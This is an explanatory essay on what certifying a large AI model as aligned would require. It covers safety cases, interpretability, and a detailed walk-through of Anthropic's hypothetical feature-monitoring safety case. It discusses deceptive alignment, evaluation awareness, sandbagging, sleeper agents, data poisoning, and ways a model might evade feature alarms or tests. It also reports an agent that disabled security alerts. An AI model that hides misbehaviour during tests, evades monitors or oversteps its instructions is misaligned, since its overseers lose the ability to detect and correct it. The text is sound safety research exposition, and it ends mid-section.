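# When a large AI model would be understood well enough to certify it as aligned

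## What it would mean to certify a model as aligned

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the training data and procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. A network can work without its developers understanding what it has learned, and in almost all cases they don't understand it, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

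A model is aligned if it tends to act as its developers intend. Certifying it would mean stating in writing that a named model meets a named standard of alignment, in a form that outsiders can check. No frontier model (one within about a year of the state of the art) has such a certificate.

### Aligned, safe and incapable

People often confuse three reassuring claims about a model. The first is that it is aligned, meaning that its dispositions are the intended ones. The second is that it is safe in a given deployment, meaning that the setting keeps serious harm unlikely whatever the model's dispositions are. The third is that it is too weak to do serious harm even if it were disposed to.

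Alignment alone does not determine whether a model is safe. A misaligned model that cannot write working malware will not cause a cyber disaster. A more capable misaligned model might still be safe for summarising documents if it has no network connection and a person reads each summary. An aligned model becomes dangerous if thieves copy and retrain it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) asks auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. Alignment mainly affects unintended behaviour, so even a perfect alignment certificate would leave much of the risk from the other three unaddressed.

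Alignment is also the most demanding of these claims, because it isn't limited to a particular setting. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes measuring alignment as finding out how far a model can be trusted to behave as intended "across every situation it might encounter". Behavior can count as a failure of alignment even if the model has no hostile goal. OpenAI reports a case in which a user told an agent (a model that acts through software tools) not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

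For some years developers could argue that their models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that this was probably the cleanest argument against a catastrophe from current models. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since February 2025 the AI Security Institute) took a similar view in 2024 of risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable. In 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. Those attacks were far short of a catastrophe, but a developer who can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause one has to argue either that the model wouldn't do so or that the developer would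 stop it.

### Certificates and safety cases

*Conformity assessment*, a page from the international standards organisation ISO, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. For alignment, the hard part is setting those requirements. Nobody has written down which dispositions a model would have to show, and under what examination, to pass.

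Existing certificates and audits cover company management and legal compliance, not whether a model is aligned. Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate under ISO 42001, an AI governance standard, which covers the company's management system rather than Claude's dispositions. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law and a registry of auditors. Despite that headline, developers do not need an audit to do business in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, and auditors do not have to register until 2029. In November the state's governor released recommendations that go further but are not law. Random Lengths News' *California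 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists among them baseline standards set by the state and compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Evaluators may also not be independent, because they depend on contracts with the companies they examine. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the California laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

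Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but deception by the model is a further problem.

A safety case sets out the reasoning that might support a certificate's verdict. AISI, following a British Ministry of Defence standard, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. In a later post, AISI breaks this into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. Anthropic uses the same definition. It thinks a mathematical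 guarantee of real-world safety probably can't be achieved, and that a safety case should ideally conclude with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

So a safety case concludes that a model is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and the model's alignment is at most a premise. Suppose a developer claims that its model can work on the developer's own code without serious risk of sabotage. The developer might argue that the model is unable to sabotage anything, which AISI calls an inability argument and has published a template for. If that fails, according to Anthropic, the developer must show either that its tests and monitoring would hold up against a model motivated to defeat them, or that the model is aligned enough not to try. In 2024, AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those that existed then.

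### Why a clean test record is not enough

Watching how a model behaves gives only limited evidence that it behaves as intended, for two reasons. As OpenAI says, nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so evaluators test it in a limited number and hope that the results carry over. Good behaviour can also have more than one cause.

A toy example adapted from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this. Two robots each move around a small grid for five runs, and their designers want them to go to corner A. During the first two runs, which are training, the designers correct any robot that goes elsewhere, which changes its aim to A. After that they leave the robots alone. The first robot already aims to reach A, so it goes there in both training runs. The second robot aims to reach corner B in as many runs as possible, and it knows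 how the training works. If it goes to B in the first run, the designers will change its aim to A, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it will keep its aim and can reach B in the remaining three. So it goes to A during training, just as the first robot does.

After two runs the records are identical. On the third run one robot turns left and the other turns right.

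The paper calls the second robot's situation deceptive alignment, meaning that a model behaves well because it is being trained or tested but has different aims. The paper presented this as a hypothetical and proposed three conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must be able to represent the fact that training is selecting it for some other objective. And it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. A model that meets all three conditions has a reason to produce the same record as an aligned model would.

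A model can act on that reason only if it can tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and separate it from the propensity to think about the question unprompted and act on the answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and behaving differently because of it. The distinction matters because a model can recognise a test and write nothing about it. Current frontier models tell tests from real use well above chance. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced such awareness so often.

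Li and colleagues point out that awareness of being tested might also make a model behave worse, because nothing in a simulation has consequences. OpenAI found something similar. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test rather than the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were good for comparing models even where they were wrong about the absolute rate of misbehaviour.

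Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the general problem formally. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model's alignment, and let E be a finite test procedure. Write P_θ(D) for the probability of seeing test data D if θ is true. Suppose

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D that E can produce.

Then no rule that uses only the test data can separate θ from θ′. Evaluation awareness makes such pairs easy to construct. If a model's behaviour depends on a signal correlated with testing, it can match another model whenever the signal is present and differ from it when the signal is absent. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model complied fully when the prompt carried explicit signs of evaluation and less reliably when the same intent was only implicit.

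The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such a model. The demonstration shows that someone can build one on purpose. Santos-Grueiro says that tests remain useful because they find violations and put bounds on behaviour within the conditions tested. But tests alone cannot distinguish an aligned model from any other model that would have passed. Santos-Grueiro argues that this requires information beyond inputs and outputs.

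### Looking inside

A developer has that information in one sense, since it can read every number in its own network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make sense of those numbers by studying the mechanisms that produce a trained network's behaviour. Six terms from the field recur below.

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations are different for every input. They are the closest thing there is to a record of what the model did to reach its answer.

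A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that appears to stand for one concept. Researchers first looked for concepts in single units, but found that a single unit tends to respond to several kinds of thing, so they turned to patterns across many units. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three units. A researcher runs the network on various texts about cats and averages the activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). These three numbers define what may be the "cat" direction. The researcher then scores a new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in that direction and adding the results. A text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, so it is more likely to be about cats than a text with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0), which scores 0.08.

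Adding a cut-off to that score gives a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects one property from the activations. How well a probe works depends on the examples used to build it. If they were all about pets, it may miss lions. A probe also detects correlation, so a working probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Someone has to think of a concept before building a probe for it. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to avoid this requirement. This second, smaller network learns to represent activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. The method relies on the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has units if each feature is rarely active. The rebuilt activations do not match the originals exactly. Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge that the field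 has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable computation. These computations can be very different from what a person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

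*Steering* means changing the activations along a chosen direction and seeing how behaviour changes. Unlike probing, it can provide evidence that the direction has some causal role, because the researcher made the change. Researchers have applied both tools to evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite work in which probes distinguished test from deployment using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, and other experiments in which steering along related directions changed safety-relevant behaviour. The internals therefore contain some information that the test record leaves out.

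### What a certifier would have to answer

If a certifier had used all of these tools on a frontier model and had an explanation of why it behaves well, they would still need answers to five questions before certifying it.

- Is the explanation true? It might describe the computation that the model really performs, or it might be a plausible story that fits the same outputs.
- Does it concern alignment? A feature that responds to text about honesty is not obviously a disposition to be honest.
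- Has the examination missed anything? The certifier may have explained a great deal of harmless computation and overlooked the small part that matters.
- Has anyone tested the method itself, on models with flaws that the testers planted, and how often did it clear a flawed one?
- How sure is sure enough, given what the model will be allowed to do and who pays if the verdict is wrong?

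## A finished assessment on paper: Anthropic's 2024 sketch

The most detailed published picture of a finished assessment is hypothetical. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roger Grosse wrote out three arguments that a developer might use to defend its decision to deploy a very capable model. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk that Anthropic had not yet defined when Grosse wrote. The company expected it to cover models that could, for example, copy themselves and prevent their own shutdown, or do AI research on their own. The first of Grosse's arguments depends on looking inside the model with a sparse autoencoder or something similar.

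Grosse described the experiments in the past tense, as if the developer had run them, but he invented the results and made them optimistic. He wrote that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk", and that the sketches were not Anthropic's policy. AISI thought that nobody should expect safety case sketches written in 2024 to be high-confidence, and that their purpose was to map uncertainties and open problems. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that when Anthropic later wrote a misalignment safety case for a real model, Claude Opus 4, the work ran into constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

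The sketch is still worth going through because Grosse attached a result to almost every step, so a reader can tell what would count as passing.

### What the developer has to rule out

The developer in the scenario can't show that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. It also can't show that the model is too weak to cheat on its tests. That leaves three threats, which Grosse groups together as sabotage:

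- **Sabotaging the organisation (T1).** Staff use the model widely, and it does damage over many separate interactions, for instance by putting subtle vulnerabilities into software or writing misleading summaries of experiments.
- **Hiding behaviour until deployment (T2).** The model recognises tests and either underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or appears to have more benign motives than it has.
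- **Undermining oversight (T3).** The developer uses the model to grade tests, interpret features or monitor deployments, and the model skews this work so that the developer deploys an unsafe model, possibly a version of itself.

The developer makes two main claims in response. The first (C1.1) is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off an alarm that leads to a detailed analysis of the session. The second (C1.2) is that the developer would catch the model if it changed its apparent abilities, motives or behaviour depending on whether it was being tested or deployed.

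Together, the two claims imply that the developer would find out if the model were misaligned in a way that led to sabotage. They don't imply that the model is aligned. The developer doesn't have to explain why the model behaves well, or show that the features are real parts of its reasoning, which Grosse thinks would be hard. So on this account, to understand a model well enough, a developer only needs to be able to detect this kind of misalignment, which is a much lower bar than explaining the model completely.

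The first claim is also weaker than it looks. It depends on a subclaim that the alarm will detect worrying patterns of reasoning "with high probability", provided they occur consistently enough to cause a bad outcome. This is more reassuring about slow sabotage spread over hundreds of interactions, where the alarm gets many chances, than about a single decisive act.

One commenter on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, asked why the second claim matters if the developer monitors the model in deployment anyway. One answer is that developers choose safeguards partly based on test results, so a model that hides an ability during testing may get weaker safeguards than it needs. An alarm in deployment would come only after those safeguards had been chosen.

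### Choosing which features to watch

The developer first trains sparse autoencoders, or uses some similar method, on every layer of the model (S1.1). Layers are the network's successive stages of computation. This training produces a very large dictionary of features, most of them about ordinary things. The developer also lists human concepts that bear on sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas, social reasoning and malign plans, then searches the dictionary for matching features in two ways.

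One way is to have another AI model label every feature and pick out those that match the list. The labelling model has to be weak enough that it has not triggered any of the sabotage tests, or it might deliberately mislabel features. Grosse worries that a model this weak may be unable to interpret the subtlest features. A stronger labeller would need to be checked, and so would whatever was used to check it.

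The other way is to make the model misbehave, by instructing it to or by steering it, and see which features become active.

People then sort the candidates by hand into two groups (S1.2). A single activation of a feature of moderate concern, such as one for deception, is not very worrying, because a model might activate it while helping someone write a mystery novel. But frequent activation in a particular context might point to a problem. A feature of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in benign situations that a single activation justifies ending the session.

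The distinction is clear enough on paper, but it is hard to see how researchers would find features of high concern. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur on some of the inputs researchers use. By definition, features of high concern almost never occur in normal use, so researchers would need other inputs. Asking the model to behave badly probably isn't enough, because a well-trained model should refuse catastrophic requests.

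Features of moderate concern are easier to find. A model lies harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman, and a deception feature learned from such cases might also activate when the model falsely assures a user that some code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill adds that researchers would have to test whether it does. A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem, and suggested that the developer might need circuits, or a rule combining several features, instead of single features.

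### The alarm

The developer monitors these features in both internal and external deployments (M1.1). When a feature of moderate concern activates, the system alerts the user and, if the user has agreed, logs the activation for analysis. When a feature of high concern activates, the system ends the session, and researchers investigate if they have permission to read it.

If features of high concern activate "more than a handful of times" at this stage, the model fails, and the developer withdraws it and goes back to a weaker one. If researchers catch the model attempting something that would have been extremely harmful, the developer also stops using closely related models and makes the information public.

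This is a demanding standard. Suppose a model handles ten million sessions a day and "a handful" means five. To stay in service for 100 days, its features of high concern could activate by mistake in at most five of those billion sessions. A less sensitive alarm would give fewer false alarms but might also miss real sabotage.

Researchers have kept working on this kind of monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists alerts on unexpected features as one of several approaches. Others use probes to look for malicious intent in a layer, track the causal effects between parts of a circuit, or flag activations that differ from a baseline of normal behaviour. Grosse thought that a broadly similar argument could use probes or circuits instead of features, so the outline of the assessment doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, although the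 evidence for each step would have to change.

### Making the model believe that nobody is watching

The alarm does little about a model that behaves well only during tests, so the developer also runs a steering experiment (M1.2). For each test it is worried about, the developer writes two openings, one stating that the model is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring the conversation, and the other stating that this is a test before release. The developer then steers one or more "truth features", which are closely related to whether the model treats a statement as true, so that the model acts as if it believed the opening.

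Some of these tests measure ability. Others are honeypots, staged situations that give a misaligned model an apparent opportunity to do harm. Grosse gives three results that together would count as a pass:

- On the ability tests, the model does not score significantly higher when it believes that nobody is monitoring it. A sandbagging model would.
- In the honeypots, the model never takes the opportunity to misbehave when it believes that nobody is monitoring it.
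- The features of concern, such as deception and malign planning, show no significant difference in activation between the two versions.

This experiment addresses the possibility that a misaligned model has a clean test record because it recognises tests. If so, changing its belief that it is being tested should change its behaviour. Evaluators who see only inputs and outputs can tell the model that it is in deployment, but they can't ensure that it believes them.

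A misaligned model can also pass the experiment if the steering fails. It will go on believing that it is in a test and behave the same way under both openings, just as an aligned model would. A pass is therefore informative only if the developer has separate evidence that the steering changed the model's belief. One of the four validations below is meant to supply that evidence.

### Keeping the features out of training

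The developer must also never have used the learned features in training the model (M1.3), because otherwise the model might have learned to avoid activating them. To pass this step, the developer has to show from its records that no training objective used the features, but it doesn't have to run an experiment.

The rule protects the alarm only if a model can't learn to suppress its own features in some other way. In Grosse's sketch, the developer asserts that suppressing them without any training signal would take abilities well beyond what it considers plausible. According to a note in the original post, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, a real safety case would have to justify this assertion, and the justification is not yet clear.

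A commenter proposed starting with a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco that activates the feature as little as possible, then test whether larger models do better. If models were good at this, the developer's assertion would be hard to defend.

### The four validations

So far the developer has an alarm and a steering experiment, but no evidence that either one works. Grosse adds four validations. Two use model organisms, which are models that researchers trained to have a known flaw.

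#### Do the features catch bad reasoning? (V1.1)

The developer tests its search for worrying features on three model organisms that it considers representative of the most plausible kinds of malign AI. If features stay stable during the later stages of training, it can learn them once, on the model as it was before those stages, and check that they work on the organisms. If features aren't stable, it has to repeat the whole search on each organism, without using any information about how colleagues trained the flaw in.

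The assessment passes if three things are true in every organism. Some features of concern activate every time the model misbehaves, those features don't activate in situations the developer believes to be benign, and switching them off stops the harmful behaviour. This last result is evidence that the features help cause the behaviour.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion thought the developer would be concluding too much from this. One objected that the claim about the alarm requires known features to be necessary for sabotage in general, while the experiment shows only that they were necessary in those three models. Sabotage might also come from an unknown combination of features, or from a mechanism that features describe badly. This commenter expected the evidence to get weaker as models become more capable, because they will have more ways to commit sabotage.

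Another commenter was more favourable, provided that researchers could find a feature that was necessary for every instance of misbehaviour in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and could find it without much tuning on those instances. The commenter would then be more than 80% confident of catching any particular sabotage attempt by a scheming model at this level. The commenter thought this could cut the risk from deployment more than fivefold if the developer could also prove what had happened and shut the model down, but doubted that researchers would find such a feature.

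Successes on three organisms also don't establish much. A rough guess in one comment put the chance that the monitoring would completely fail in real deployment at about a third, even after three successes. A method that worked on only 70% of misaligned models would still pass on three independently chosen ones about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343).

#### Does the dictionary leave anything out? (V1.2)

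An alarm can't respond to a feature the dictionary doesn't contain, so the developer estimates how little training data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context. The developer passes if it has trained the dictionary on enough data for it to learn the features such a backdoor would involve.

#### Does the steering change what the model believes? (V1.3)

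The developer tests the truth features by observing when they activate and by changing them to see whether the model's behaviour shifts as it would if the model's belief had changed. The developer passes if both kinds of evidence support the interpretation and come from settings similar enough to the openings of the tests that the result should carry over.

#### Does the whole procedure catch a misaligned model? (V1.4)

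The last validation is a contest that Grosse calls a red-blue game. The red team tries to build a misaligned model that can misbehave in a specific context without detection, such as a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until some cue sets it off. The blue team then runs the entire procedure on the model, from training the dictionary to monitoring the features.

The red team knows how the blue team's procedure works but not which features the blue team has chosen to watch. The developer believes the same is true of the real model. The red team can build its model however it likes, but it has to explain how the flaw could plausibly arise in training. For example, if it edits the weights so that the model responds strangely to one exact sequence of text, it might argue that an attacker could cause the same behavior by planting documents in the training data.

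The blue team passes if it catches the sleeper agent in every experiment, either before the pretend deployment or in the act.

### Which step carries the weight

The two main claims rest on separate lines of reasoning:

> **Alarm:** the dictionary contains the relevant features → the developer finds them → they activate whenever the model reasons towards sabotage → the developer investigates and stops the model in time → no undetected sabotage (C1.1)
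>
> **Steering:** the truth features change what the model believes → the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test → the test results hold in deployment (C1.2)
>
> **Red-blue game:** tests the whole procedure at once

Each line is only as strong as its weakest step, and the fourth step of the alarm line gets no validation of its own. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that this step contains two unstated claims: that developers will reliably recognise egregious behaviour when they analyse a flagged session, and that they will stop it before it causes harm. Neither claim is obviously true if the model writes code faster than people can read it.

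The red-blue game is the most important part of the safety case, which Grosse describes as "ultimately backstopped" by it. The developer can be unsure whether features are real, or whether its list of worrying concepts is complete, and still have grounds for confidence if the procedure keeps catching models that skilled opponents have built to evade it. But if the blue team regularly lost, no amount of evidence about individual features would make the safety case sound.

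But this means the assessment rests mainly on a track record with artificial cases. The features are also validated on model organisms, so the two most important checks could fail together if real misalignment doesn't resemble what researchers build.

Safety engineers have a broader complaint about such arguments. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that safety cases for AI tend to rely on the developer finding nothing wrong with a model when it is about to be deployed. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they base their case for safety on engineering decisions made throughout development as well as on test results.

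Much of this applies to the sketch. Apart from the rule about keeping features out of training, it contains almost nothing about what the developer did to make the model aligned. But Grosse meant the alarm as an independent check on the developer's other alignment work, and expected a real safety case to combine several approaches.

### The limitations Grosse lists

Each limitation in Grosse's own list leaves a question for the certifier.

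| Limitation | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| A feature for harmful intent may also activate when the model writes about Voldemort, so usable features of high concern may not exist | Does the feature reflect the model's own aims? |
| Features may describe the model's reasoning badly | Is the explanation true? |
| The model's representations may change over a long session | Does the explanation stay true while the model works? |
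| Steering may fail to convince the model, or may produce activations so unusual that the model notices | Did the experiment change what the model believed? |
| The dictionary may lack some features, especially those behind a planted backdoor | Has the examination missed anything? |
| Nobody has settled what counts as winning the red-blue game | When has the method passed its own test? |
| Real misalignment may arise in ways that the model organisms don't reproduce | Do results on planted flaws carry over to real ones? |
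| Promises of privacy may prevent researchers from reading flagged sessions | What should a developer do about an alarm that it can't investigate? |

Grosse deliberately left the acceptable level of risk off the list. He set no target for the probability of catastrophe because the right target would depend on information he didn't yet have. He also gave no probabilities for the individual steps because he couldn't predict how much confidence future research would justify in each.

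## What would show that a model is understood

Grosse's sketch requires a developer to show that it would catch a misaligned model, but not to explain why its model behaves well. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed testing whether the developer can give that explanation. Evaluators would examine whether the developer knows what sort of model training produced and why it produced that one, as well as examining the finished model.

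Hubinger didn't want to rely on tests of finished models because a deceptive model would be trying to pass them. Preventing deception during training might be easier, since the developer doesn't necessarily have to outwit a capable opponent. He also worried that society would settle on a weak standard too early. If people came to consider a model safe because it passed a set of behavioural tests, it might become almost impossible to get developers to do the harder work of ruling out deception. He still wanted behavioural tests, partly because they might give researchers their first deceptive model to study.

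He thought a standard based on understanding should meet four requirements:

- It should not depend on any one technique. A developer might explain its model by examining the internals, but it might also give an argument about the training process.
- It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger wasn't sure that anyone had ever understood a model this well, so there might be no successful example to copy.
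- It should get stricter as models become more capable.
- It should cover the worst case. A developer might explain its model's behaviour on typical inputs perfectly and know nothing about the rare input that causes a disaster.

### Four candidate tests

Hubinger looked for an existing test that met these requirements and didn't find one. The first candidate was causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by scrambling everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. He objected that an explanation could pass by treating the entire model as relevant to everything. The method also accepts explanations in only one form, and it measures average performance over a chosen set of inputs.

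Auditing games, such as the red-blue game in Grosse's sketch, measure how good the tools are, not how well a developer understands the particular model it wants to deploy. But Hubinger thought the games could support a broader case.

Accurate prediction would not be enough to show that a model is understood, although it looks more promising as a test because a certifier ultimately wants to know what the model will do in new situations. A developer can predict well without understanding anything, for instance by training a second, similar model and watching what it does. The most important predictions are also impossible to check. For example, a model could behave well until it is shown the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. It might treat the factors as a sign that the world has changed and the tests are over. Evaluators could not test for this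 because they do not have the factors.

The fourth candidate, which Hubinger suggested in a comment on his own post, is whether a developer can fix a failure found by testers purely by removing training data. Developers can usually fix a specific failure by training on examples of it, which takes little insight. To fix it by deletion, they have to know what the model learned from which data. Retraining a frontier model every time something goes wrong would be too expensive, so Hubinger hoped that someone would find a cheaper approximation. He thought passing would be real evidence of understanding, but he didn't know whether it would be necessary or sufficient.

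He also considered a weaker standard, under which the developer must explain each failure after it happens. Explaining every past failure exactly would still be demanding, but the standard only works if AI advances slowly enough for the early failures to be recoverable.

### Causal scrubbing

Interpretability researchers have mostly judged explanations by ad hoc methods. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a systematic test to replace these. Any explanation of a network implies that many details don't matter. If the explanation is right, researchers should be able to scramble those details without making the network perform worse.

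The researcher first draws the network as a graph of connected computations. The explanation is a second, simpler graph, and the researcher states which part of the network corresponds to each part of the explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of such correspondences, in which a good explanation is an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies what the network does.

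Next, the researcher swaps activations between inputs. Redwood gives the example of a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Their first numbers are both above 3, so if the hypothesis is right, part A's activation means the same thing for both. The researcher can therefore run the network on the first input but give part A the activation it had on the second. Part C can take its activation from any input.

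The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in one run. It uses activations from real inputs because setting a part to zero might put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which could change its performance for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

Finally, the researcher compares losses. A loss measures how badly a model does at its task, so lower is better. The usual score is

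recovered performance = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

The baseline is the loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers so that they are unrelated to the model's outputs. Suppose the original loss is 1.0, the scrubbed loss is 1.2 and the baseline is 3.0. The explanation recovers (3.0 − 1.2) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 90% of the performance.

The score doesn't show whether the missing 10% is harmless. It would be the same if the explanation were slightly imprecise everywhere, adding 0.2 to the loss on each input, or if it were exactly right on 99% of inputs and badly wrong on the other 1%, adding 20 to the loss on each of those.

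For alignment the problem is worse, because the behaviour that matters may be much rarer than 1 in 100. If the explanation omits a mechanism that makes the model sabotage its work on one input in 100,000, and this adds 10 to the loss on that input, the average loss rises by 0.0001, which is 0.005% of the performance to be explained. The missing 10% could include 2,000 mechanisms of that size, and even an explanation that scored 99.99% could omit two.

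Redwood tried the method on a small network that judges whether brackets are balanced, as in "(())" but not "())(". The explanation was that three components called attention heads supply the important information. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the researchers added an account of how the first two heads do their check, the explanation recovered 88% of the performance. Adding an account of the third head instead recovered 84%, and adding both recovered 72%. The score fell because a more specific explanation allows more swaps, so there are more ways for it to be wrong. A vague explanation can therefore score better than a detailed one that is closer to the truth.

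It isn't clear how good 72% is. One of the method's inventors later wrote that his biggest regret about the research was believing he could interpret such scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but at the scores the researchers were getting, he thought the explanations might be good enough for alignment work or nearly useless.

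### False explanations that pass

A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, as *Causal Scrubbing* shows with a constructed example. A model is asked whether the last digit of a scrambled code is 0 or 1, and it can't do better than chance. Half the questions are easy, with 2 points for a right answer and minus 1 for a wrong one. The other half are hard, with 10 points and minus 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The best strategy is to guess on the easy questions and decline the hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per question.

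Suppose the hypothesis is, falsely, that the model guesses on easy questions and knows the answers to hard ones. On a hard question whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing can swap in any question for which the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. Half of these are easy questions on which the model happened to guess 1. So the scrubbed model answers half of the hard questions, all correctly. Its average score rises to about 2.6 points, roughly ten times the real model's, because the hypothesis lets causal scrubbing use the correct answers to choose which questions to swap in.

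Causal scrubbing also can't tell which of two properties a component detects if they always occur together in the data. This could easily happen in an alignment assessment. In a set of test conversations, the user might benefit exactly when the evaluator approves, and an explanation based on the wrong property would score as well as the correct one.

The inventors proposed letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would expose the false hypothesis about the guessing game. But they didn't know how to combine two explanations that divide up the network in incompatible ways, so an opponent with a very different account of the model might be unable to add it to the hypothesis.

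### When everything matters

An explanation is sufficient if the parts it names are enough to produce the behaviour. It is necessary, in Hubinger's sense, if the behaviour depends on all of those parts. Causal scrubbing tests only for sufficiency. If a developer's explanation is that every part of the model matters in every respect, there is nothing to scramble, so the explanation recovers 100% of the performance without showing how the model works.

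A reply to Hubinger described work at Redwood that partly addressed this. The researchers had a computer search for explanations under a penalty for size, measured by how many dimensions of the network's activations an explanation used. The explanation "everything matters" would then receive the largest penalty. But the search could also leave out something real to reduce the penalty, so an opponent was allowed to put back any part that the explanation had treated as unimportant. The explanation failed if this had a sizeable effect on the network's predictions.

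The reply conceded that this didn't deal with every concern. A size penalty also trades completeness for simplicity, and somebody has to decide how much. If a rare, dangerous mechanism takes many dimensions to describe and hardly affects the average loss, the search will drop it to make the description smaller. The opponent may not detect the omission if it looks at the same average.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns these ideas into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. At least one real circuit, which completes the documentation of computer code, passed the test for minimality. For two others, researchers could remove a fifth of the connections with little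 effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. So even explanations published by experts sometimes contain many unnecessary parts.

### Compact proofs

Another way to grade an explanation is to see whether it helps someone prove a claim about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". Without understanding the model, anyone can prove in one line that its accuracy is at least 0%, or establish its exact accuracy with a very long calculation that runs it on every possible input. A researcher who understands the model should be able to write a fairly short proof that guarantees a fairly tight bound.

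*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation can come from anywhere, so the test doesn't favour one technique for finding explanations. The worst case concerns the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces those parts with typical activations, whereas the proof has to hold even if they do as much damage as they could, so a false explanation can't get a good grade by luck.

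The models were tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each one read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Each network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies whatever it attends to. The largest number gets most of the attention, so the network usually outputs that number.

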